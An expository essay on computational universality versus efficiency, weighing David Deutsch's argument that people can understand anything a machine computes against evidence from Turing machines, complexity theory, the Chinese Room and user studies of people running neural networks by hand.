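# Computational universality versus efficiency: whether people can run, in practice, what a machine has learned

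## What a universal computer is, and what "efficient" means

A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is limited, and so is a person with a pencil, a rulebook and as much paper as they need. Mathematicians worked out the idea in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, to settle which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. The separate question of how much time and memory a procedure uses grew into its own field, computational complexity theory, from the 1960s onwards. A person could therefore, in principle, repeat by hand every step that a trained neural network takes, but they might not finish in a lifetime and might learn little from doing it.

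In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. Multiplication pairs 12 and 34 with 408, however the answer is worked out. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and most functions have many. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites methods that take about n log n log log n steps. For thousand-digit numbers, that is about 33,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. A machine is whatever carries out the algorithm, such as a chip or a clerk. Two machines can therefore compute the same function with completely different algorithms, so someone can know which function a machine computes without knowing anything about its algorithm.

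### Turing's clerk

In 1936 the word "computer" still meant a person. Many thousands of people did calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Alan Turing set out to describe everything such a clerk could compute in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936).

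Turing gave the clerk paper ruled into squares, then argued that one long strip of squares would serve as well. The clerk writes with a finite set of symbols, because an infinite set would include some too alike to tell apart. Turing allowed only a finite number of "states of mind" for much the same reason. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell a row of fifteen 9s from a row of sixteen at a glance, for example. The symbols in view and the present state of mind together determine the clerk's next act and next state of mind. The act is either to change a symbol or to look at another square nearby.

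A Turing machine works the same way without the clerk. It scans a tape one square at a time, and a finite table of rules replaces the clerk's states of mind. Turing's first example starts in state b on a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit for rough notes.

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| b | prints 0, moves one square right | c |
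| c | moves one square right | e |
| e | prints 1, moves one square right | f |
| f | moves one square right | b |

Logicians use "effective method" for a procedure that consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which an effective method exists. It is also named after Alonzo Church because he independently proposed an equivalent definition in the same year as Turing, without mentioning machines. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, since "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing admitted that the arguments for it had to be appeals to intuition. Still, these very different definitions pick out exactly the same functions, which is strong evidence for the thesis.

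A person can follow any Turing machine's rules step by step, and so can in principle compute whatever the machine computes. There are some functions that neither can compute. For example, Turing proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

### One machine that runs all the others

A rule table is finite text, so a machine can read it from a tape like any other input. Turing worked out a code that turns each table into a string of letters and then into a whole number. The four-line table above becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

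He then gave the full rules for a single machine that takes such a description and behaves as the described machine would. Its tape starts with the description, after which it writes snapshots of the described machine, each recording what is on that machine's tape, which square it is scanning and what state it is in. To advance one step, the universal machine marks the state and the scanned symbol in the latest snapshot, then compares them with each rule in turn, letter by letter, until it finds the one that applies. It writes a new snapshot with the change made, prints any new digit, and begins again.

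A universal machine can simulate, or emulate, another machine by reproducing its computation step by step. It can do this for every machine because it receives the task as data, so it doesn't need to be built for that task. Anything that can follow the universal machine's rules is also universal, including a patient clerk.

### Time, memory and the length of the program

Turing took account of the clerk's limited attention and memory, and he justified his definitions by the limits of human memory. He set no limit on hours or paper, and the rulebook may be of any finite length. A method can therefore be effective in the technical sense but unworkable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of testing whether a logical formula is true in every case by drawing up a truth table, with one row for each combination of true and false among its variables. The method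 needs only persistence, but n variables give 2ⁿ rows, so it is unworkable in practice beyond a few variables.

A program can be too long to use, just as it can be too slow. Any function with a finite number of possible inputs has a trivial program that lists every input with its answer. For a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs, that list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which is too many for anyone to store, even though looking one up requires no thought.

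Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n. It is exponential, in the strict sense, if the number of steps multiplies by at least a fixed factor greater than one each time n goes up by one. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows polynomially.

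| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 10 the last two rows are almost equal. At n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second and 2ⁿ steps in about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps with 2ⁿ steps. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle an n³ problem with n ten times as large, but a 2ⁿ problem with n only about 10 larger.

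In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, the logician Kurt Gödel raised a problem that shows how much "computable" and "efficiently computable" can differ. Church and Turing had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can do this by trying all of the roughly 2ⁿ possible strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Limiting the proof's length makes the problem computable, but it doesn't make this search practical. Gödel also saw that nobody had ruled out a much faster method, and that if one took a number of steps proportional to n or n², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

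P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as a completed Sudoku. Gödel's question, in its general form, is whether P and NP are the same class, and it was still open in December 2026.

"Polynomial" is only a stand-in for "fast". Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one is faster for every n from 2 up to about 31 trillion. He defends the convention on the grounds that, in practice, polynomial algorithms have turned out to be usable and exponential ones unusable often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), allows that P might equal NP through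 an algorithm too slow ever to use, or that the classes might differ while existing programs still work well for the cases people care about.

Much of the hardness that people treat as known is also conjecture. Theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm for checking whether a logical formula can be true is fundamentally faster than exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in passing in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, though he still puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. For a great many problems, we can say only that nobody knows a fast method, not that none exists.

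Simulation is efficient by the polynomial standard. Turing's universal machine is wasteful because it keeps every snapshot it writes. After it has simulated t steps, its tape holds about t snapshots, each up to about t symbols long, and it runs back and forth over all of them to write the next one. Even so, the total number of steps stays below a fixed power of t. Later designs with more than one tape need only about t log t steps. For a million steps, that is an overhead of roughly twenty times, multiplied by a constant that depends on the simulated machine. For this reason, the choice between one tape and two, or between ways of encoding the input, almost never changes whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time. Quantum computers may be an exception, because they can solve some problems in polynomial time that no one knows how to solve in polynomial time on an ordinary machine.

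But the theory ignores constant factors, which matter to a person doing the computation by hand. A billionfold slowdown is a constant factor, and it turns one second into nearly 32 years. Whether a particular clerk can carry out a particular simulation depends on how much time and paper are available and how long a rulebook anyone can use. "Efficient" in the everyday sense means within such limits, so a computation can be efficient in theory without being efficient in practice.

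### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple ones. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the unit passes on 0. Units form layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives the output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. The network's learned representations are the internal quantities, and the operations on them, by which it encodes and uses what it has learned. For example, one quantity might rise whenever a text is in French, even though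 nobody designed or named it. Interpretability researchers, who study these internals, also use "universality" to mean that similar features recur across separately trained networks, which is a different idea from the universality of computers.

Turing's clerk could do all of this arithmetic without understanding it, because an effective method by definition requires no insight. Someone who runs the four-line table above will see what it does within a minute, but that is because the table is small.

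Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), recalls Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can determine even simple facts about the function an arbitrary Turing machine computes. This did little harm with most programs, because the people who wrote them knew how they were supposed to work. A trained network has no such author, so Fortnow thinks that for the most part people can only observe which outputs go with which inputs. Anyone who has the file of weights can read every number in it, so that view is too strong if it means that the inside is hidden, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Fortnow also wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that theorists know of no way to handle even efficient algorithms, as a class, other than simulating them.

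So a person can in principle run any neural network, and it is an open question whether they can also understand it. The physicist David Deutsch has argued from universality that people can understand anything a machine computes. But understanding may require something much shorter than the full run, and for computationally irreducible processes there may be nothing shorter.

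## The argument that people can understand anything a machine computes

Deutsch's argument from universality, applied to what a machine has learned, has five steps:

1. A person with writing materials is a universal computer.
2. Whatever a machine has learned is a computation.
3. A person can therefore run it.
4. Whoever can run it can come to understand it.
5. Only limits of speed and memory remain, and tools can remove them.

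If every step of the argument holds, people can understand any neural network, whatever its size. The claim that a person can run anything a machine has learned is fairly easy to defend, but it is much harder to show that running it leads to understanding, or that people understand what their tools compute for them.

### Deutsch's case

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can think about anything a person can. Some people worry that such machines might be as far above us as we are above insects. Deutsch answers that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory, and technology can make those limits the same for both.

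His argument that thinking is computation starts from physics. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics make an object do, in any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program can emulate it too.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch writes that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. The other possibility is that our brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply. Part of the world would then be impossible to explain, and Deutsch thinks that believing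 this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Some concepts might still need special hardware. Deutsch discussed that possibility in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. If mathematical insight depended on one part of the brain, someone born without that part could use an artificial device instead. The missing part would normally exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and the device could compute the same signals. On this view, special hardware only provides more computing capacity, which a person can add.

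### Universal computers and universal explainers

Deutsch claims that the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program. He separately claims that people are universal explainers, so they can explain anything that can be explained. He uses "understanding" to mean explanatory knowledge, such as knowing why someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood before lighting a fire. He thinks people create this knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them.

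Deutsch's defenders insist that being a universal computer is different from being a universal explainer. alanf, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, points out that Deutsch allows for levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer. Deutsch would hardly need those levels if every universal computer were a universal explainer.

Deutsch's own examples support that reading. A laptop is a universal computer, but he writes that no program to date has any idea what it is doing or why. He also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron, yet he thinks apes explain nothing. So being able to run a machine's program doesn't by itself show that a person can understand it. Whether they can depends on whether people are universal explainers.

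In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch guesses that every thinking machine would be a general-purpose explainer, like a person. The abilities that make up human thought seem to have arrived in one jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that any of them can exist without the rest, so he tentatively assumes that they can't.

Deutsch also supports his argument by comparing limits on human understanding to the supernatural. He told Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, that assuming a more powerful way of creating knowledge than the human one means invoking the supernatural. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021), that if there were a barrier to understanding, everything beyond it might as well be the work of Zeus.

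This comparison is weak because a barrier to understanding can come from the limits of the creature trying to understand. Deutsch agreed with Cowen that the universe is incomprehensible to a cat, but that doesn't make the universe supernatural. He would answer that cats can't explain anything, and that a creature able to explain anything at all can explain everything, but that is the point in dispute. If there could be several levels of explaining ability, some things might be lawful and clear to another kind of mind but beyond our understanding.

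Patel raised another objection, based on differences between people. Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether, if everyone is a universal explainer, these adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they have brain damage. He attributes the difference to what people already know and what they want enough to work for. His friend Brett Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain that could learn it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

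Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins brought up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which he took as a sign that the brain's hardware differs from person to person. Deutsch suggested that adults might be responding to some trait in the children that researchers haven't identified. That is hard to test, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since he already accepts that brains may differ in speed and memory. When he says people can understand something, he means only that nothing in their brains rules it out, even if they never will.

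### Whether a person can run what a machine has learned

A 2020 discussion on LessWrong, *The universality of computation and mind design space*, began with the question of how anyone who accepts universality can doubt that we could understand AIs. One commenter replied that people aren't universal computers, because a brain's memory is limited. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, so it can't emulate a machine with more states. A brain might not even be able to emulate a machine somewhat smaller than itself, because it uses most of its capacity to keep the body going.

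The usual reply is that people can add memory as they need it by writing things down. This seems right, and a finite amount of paper is enough, because any particular neural network has a finite number of weights and does a finite amount of arithmetic on each input. Deutsch makes a similar distinction when he says that no computer could ever simulate the whole universe. The computer would run out of time and memory, though the task requires no kind of computation that it can't do.

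People also can't wipe their brains and load new programs. The brain may have structures that nobody can change, such as the inborn grammar that some linguists believe in. These wouldn't stop someone from running a network, because Turing's clerk only has to follow the rules on the page. But they could matter a great deal for understanding, since they might limit which ideas a person can form, even if that person can follow any rule.

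Whatever a neural network has learned is a computation by construction, because a network is a long piece of arithmetic. The claim is controversial only for brains. The philosopher John Searle has argued that the computer is just the latest metaphor for the mind, after the steam engine and the telegraph, and Deutsch replies that universality is a consequence of physics.

Still, a commenter in *The universality of computation and mind design space* pointed out that hardly anything follows from the fact that something is a program. People have to study the particular program to learn, for example, whether it stops or contains loops.

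Another commenter objected that nobody in 2020 could simulate future AIs, because nobody had their code. alanf replied that people will be able to simulate an AGI once they know how to write one. alanf argued that speed and memory would then not limit people's understanding, and asked what else could.

The reply is right about simulation, but it assumes that people who can build a machine understand it. Training sets a neural network's weights, so developers can build a network and run it billions of times without being able to say how it gets its answers. A possible answer to alanf's question is that they are limited by the work of finding an explanation, or by the length of the shortest one, and running the network again reduces neither.

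### Running without understanding

A child who knows only how to count can follow these rules. Write two rows of 0s and 1s, one under the other. Working from right to left, count the 1s in each column, including any carried into it. Write 1 underneath if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, and carry a 1 to the next column if the count is two or more. Given 110 and 011, the child writes 1001.

The child has just added 6 and 3 in binary, using Boolean rules like those in a computer chip. They got every step right without knowing that this was addition. If they forgot one of the rules, they couldn't work it out again, but someone who knew the rules were for addition could. They also couldn't say what would go wrong if the carrying rule changed, or what the procedure has to do with counting apples.

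Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish or calculus is largely a matter of having an algorithm that answers a large family of questions in a reasonable time. He adds that someone can have an algorithm for a function without knowing that it is an algorithm for that function. The child has an algorithm for addition but does not know that it is for addition. A clerk with a network's weights would be in the same position, except that in many cases nobody else could tell the clerk what the procedure was for.

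Programmers have the same problem with executable files, which contain instructions for a processor but none of the names and comments its authors wrote. In *The universality of computation and mind design space*, a commenter observed that understanding such a file requires recovering something like the original source code and then studying it at length. Working through the file with pen and paper might give no more insight than letting a computer run it. A trained network has no original source code to recover.

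It is also possible to understand a computation without being able to run it. The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and follows three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) in all other cases

The Ackermann function grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody will ever write out A(5, 5). But people can easily understand from the function's rules why the calculation of A(5, 5) must end. Each value depends only on values with a smaller first number, or with the same first number and a smaller second one, and a chain of such steps can't go on forever.

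### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the best-known case of someone running a program without understanding it. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in Chinese questions. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. These answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, whether a person or a machine runs it.

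Many philosophers reject that conclusion. They commonly reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rulebook and its notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head, and still not know what any of the characters meant. Some critics respond that the person's head would then contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

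The outcome of this debate matters little to the argument from universality. Searle needs to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But running a program doesn't give a person understanding if the person in the room still doesn't understand Chinese, and philosophers who credit the whole room with understanding usually agree that the person doesn't. The version with the memorised rulebook also bears on Deutsch's claim that technology can remove the limits of memory, because the person has all the memory they need and still can't read Chinese.

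Aaronson describes another reply, which is more encouraging for the person in the room. Many critics said Searle's story misleads people by making them picture a crude program, such as a giant table that lists every possible conversation and the next thing to say. Such a table would be far too large to store. A program compact enough to run would need representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but won't commit to a view on whether such a program would be conscious.

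A curious clerk could learn from a rulebook with that kind of structure. They might notice that the rules on one page apply whenever a question contains certain characters, guess that those characters have to do with food, and test the guess on the next question. With enough guesses, they might learn some Chinese. They would learn much less from a giant table, because it holds only answers.

This is the best case for saying that anyone who can run a program can come to understand it, and it fits Deutsch's account of how people create knowledge. But the clerk learns by guessing and testing, which requires seeing the rules and the results of many runs. They could do this without doing the arithmetic, and would probably learn faster by watching a computer run the program. People's ability to carry out any computation by hand, which makes them universal computers, therefore adds almost nothing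 to their chances of understanding one.

### When a computer does the work

Deutsch expects tools to remove whatever limits remain. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If a pencil can help someone understand physics, a large enough computer might help someone understand a neural network, but it isn't obvious that the person understands anything if the computer does the work.

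Aaronson raises a version of this problem in a footnote, where he asks why pencil and paper should count as fair aids to human thought if a computer doesn't, and what an unaided mind can compute. He mentions Drucker's work showing how people can use a collection of stock photographs to extend their memory for mental arithmetic, so even mental arithmetic can depend on outside help. He doesn't answer his own question, but his discussion of an argument about waterfalls suggests an answer.

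Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam each made a version of the waterfall argument, which is meant to show that a computation has no meaning of its own. The laws of physics turn each of a million possible states of Niagara Falls into a different later state. Someone could label each starting state with a chess position, and the later state with the best move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays perfect chess, and under others it factors whole numbers. According to the argument, if any physical process can count as any computation, then what it computes depends entirely on the observer.

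Aaronson replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a state of the water, and another for turning the later state back into a good move. Whoever wrote the labels had to know the best moves already. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. The translation computes the move, so the labels are not evidence of what a waterfall can compute.

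Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in identifying the hardest problems in P. They normally show that problem A is at least as hard as problem B by giving a polynomial-time procedure that solves B using a solver for A. If both problems are in P, this shows nothing, because the procedure can solve B without the solver. Theorists therefore use much weaker procedures, such as ones whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem by itself.

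He doesn't apply this test to people who work with machines, so using it on them extends his point. For a person with a tool, the matching question is whether the tool could have done the task without the person. Einstein's pencil could not have, because it only records symbols, so the physics must have come from Einstein. At the other extreme, a chess player who secretly repeats a computer program's moves contributes as little to the chess as the waterfall did, because the program would play just as well without the player.

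Suppose someone asks a second AI system to help them understand a neural network. If they only ask what the network will do with each input and pass on the answers, they haven't understood it, because anyone else could pass on the same answers. But if the second system gives them an explanation they can use on their own, and with nothing stronger than a calculator they can predict how the network will treat new inputs or what would change if someone altered part of it, then they understand the network. This holds even though a machine found the explanation, just as students can understand a proof they could never have found. Whether people can learn a machine's concepts in this way is a separate question.

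The test has to be about explaining the network, because a tool can do nearly all of the calculating without doing any of the explaining. An astronomer who simulates a million stars on a computer could not do the sums by hand, but knows which law the program applies and why, and would notice if the results made no sense. Deutsch can fairly say that the computer has removed a limit on speed in this case, but not in cases where the tool also has to work out what is going on.

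His other option is to make the hardware part of the person. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that a brain's speed and memory are so easy to increase, and nobody can yet do it on anything like the necessary scale. Even if it becomes possible, people with the extra hardware might be unable to explain a network to people without it, much as adults can't explain semiconductor physics to a five-year-old. Adding the hardware would show that people could turn themselves into beings who understand the network, which is a weaker claim than that people can understand it as they are.

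### What remains in dispute

Despite these objections, people can in principle compute any computable function. Deutsch told Naval that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but that those computers could compute nothing ours can't. The same is true of neural networks.

People disagree partly about what "understanding" means. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen said he was sure he could never understand the distribution of the prime numbers, and asked why the universe should be any different. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything in that sense. When he calls something comprehensible, he means that people can always understand it better.

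This kind of understanding can leave out a great deal. Newton explained gravity without knowing the value of the constant in his equation. Henry Cavendish's experiment later supplied it, and Deutsch told Naval that this did not change the explanation. He also told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write it down and study its properties. By this standard, someone could understand a neural network while ignoring most of its weights and without being able to say what it will do next. Deutsch accepts that it is hard to predict an AI's choices without running it. His kind of understanding might not be enough for people deciding whether to trust a network in a new situation, because they may need to know what it will do.

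The rest of the disagreement is about how long computations take. Deutsch grants that some problems, such as planning the shortest route through a large number of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. He treats this as a limit on speed that does not affect universality. He is correct, but his claim could then be true of a network that nobody will ever have time to run by hand, let alone explain.

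## How long a person takes to run a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters (the weights and other numbers learned in training) and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Interpretability researchers call this simulatability, the term Lipton used.

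A model can be huge and still quick to run. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endings, but anyone can run it on one patient by answering 20 questions. Lipton therefore allowed for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the calculation needed for a single prediction. An ordinary neural network becomes harder to simulate in both senses as it grows, because it uses nearly all of its weights on every input.

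Lipton didn't say how long a "reasonable" time is. He thought people could disagree about it by several factors of ten but not by much more, because human cognition is limited. He also argued that no type of model is inherently easy to follow. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

### A test with a thousand people

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two, three or five input numbers, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. The neural networks had only three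 units per layer.

For the logistic regression and the network, participants worked much like Turing's clerk, filling in a worksheet that listed what to multiply and add at each step. The final answer was always yes or no, and guessing would be right half the time. Participants then answered a "what if" question, in which the researchers changed one input number slightly and asked for the model's new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blank worksheet for redoing the calculation.

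The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People ran all three models better than chance, but their "what if" answers on the networks were not significantly better than chance after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests. The 60% who ran the network correctly include people who guessed. If everyone either calculated the answer properly or guessed, only about 20% calculated it. Of the 556 people who got the network's first answer right, 61% could say what a small change would do, which fits the earlier point that running a model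 is different from understanding it.

Some people needed more than 30 minutes to run a network. Slack and colleagues suspect that many would have given up if they hadn't been worried about losing their pay. The researchers had planned to include models with ten input numbers, but dropped them after pilot runs took too long.

They also counted the operations each model performed. In a decision tree, each question counts as three operations: looking up a value, comparing it with a threshold and checking whether the path has ended. One tree needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer as the count rose for every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The other two types covered a narrower range of counts, and some participants may not have understood the task, so the study could have missed a real effect.

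Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. They tested no other type of model at that size, so they can't say whether participants failed because of the number of operations or because of something about neural networks. The figure of 100 is rough, but the models people actually use exceed it by so much that a more exact figure would hardly matter.

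### Later studies

Most later researchers have instead asked people to predict a model's output from an explanation of the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts that "simulatability" came to mean how well someone can do this. Studies with people are hard to scale up, so researchers now often have a language model do the predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models to test whether a model's own explanations make its behaviour easier to predict. Someone can predict a model's output well without carrying out any of its calculations, so this is a weaker requirement than Lipton's.

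People still find it hard to run even a simplified model by hand. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Participants used a simplified stand-in for the network, which was a decision tree at most three questions deep, a list of at most six weights, or a mixture of the two. The stand-in agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so anyone who followed it exactly would have scored about 90%. People scored 75% on wines and 79% on mushrooms with the tree in front of them, and 64% on both without it.

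They did worse when asked to change one attribute so that the network would give a different answer. For wines, they succeeded 44% of the time if they had learned the weights and 27% if they had learned the tree. The general public would probably succeed less often, because the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud during the same kind of task. Some students ignored the small products and roughly guessed whether the total would be positive. One student, who had only six numbers to multiply and add, said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

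Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would label a series of line charts. Highlighting on each chart was meant to show which part the AI had used, and participants practised on 20 charts with feedback before the test. Even when the highlighting was completely accurate, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI based its labels on. A good score is therefore only partial evidence that someone knows the rule.

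### Memory

Mental arithmetic depends on working memory, which holds the few items a person is using at the moment. Psychologists disagree about whether it holds about four items or about seven. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared a test that usually gives the lower figure with one that gives the higher, and concluded that both measure the same capacity. In their account, people taking the first test use one unit of that capacity to remember what to do. If so, someone doing arithmetic has less room for numbers because they also have to keep the procedure in mind.

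*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) studied people tracing short computer programs in their heads. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten variables with their values, such as x = 4, for two seconds each, and remembered about seven on average. When people traced whole programs, they sometimes gave one variable's value to another. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) found the same kind of mistake with lists of words. As the lists got longer, people increasingly answered with the wrong word from the list, but they very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. Someone running a neural network by hand would find mistakes like this hard to spot, because one weight looks much like another.

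Writing things down solves most of this problem, since a clerk with a worksheet needs to remember only a couple of numbers at a time. It helps less when someone has to consider several things together. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) describes an experiment in which people interpreted graphs where the effect of each variable depended on all the others, so they couldn't easily split the problem into parts. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. A network's arithmetic does split into small steps, so this limit wouldn't stop anyone from running it. But it could easily stop them from understanding what the steps do together, although experts can pack more into each item they hold in mind.

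### Speed

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key a little harder doesn't.

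Zheng and Meister's figures for other tasks vary, but not by much compared with the speed of computers:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives an even lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental processes that select what to attend to.

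The main objection is that these figures leave out what the nervous system does unconsciously. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, but that he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Working through a model by hand is a conscious task, so the low figure applies here.

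### A language model on paper

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 14 billion operations. Someone who took ten seconds over each operation and never slept would need about 4,400 years to produce one token. Bin Rawshan and colleagues assume that people take about two seconds over a mental calculation with two-digit precision. At that speed, one token would still take almost 900 years.

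A calculator wouldn't help enough, because the person would still have to read the weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, the model contains 112 billion bits. Reading them once would take about 355 years at 10 bits per second, or 79 years at 45 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading. People read English that fast partly because they can guess what comes next, which they can't do with weights.

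Computing the token takes 140 million times as many operations as the 100 or so at which Slack and colleagues saw people struggle. That is too many to do in a reasonable time, as Lipton's definition requires, even though people can argue about exactly what counts as reasonable.

Mistakes also build up. If a person gets 1% of steps wrong, a calculation of 100 steps comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps comes out right about once in 23,000 tries.

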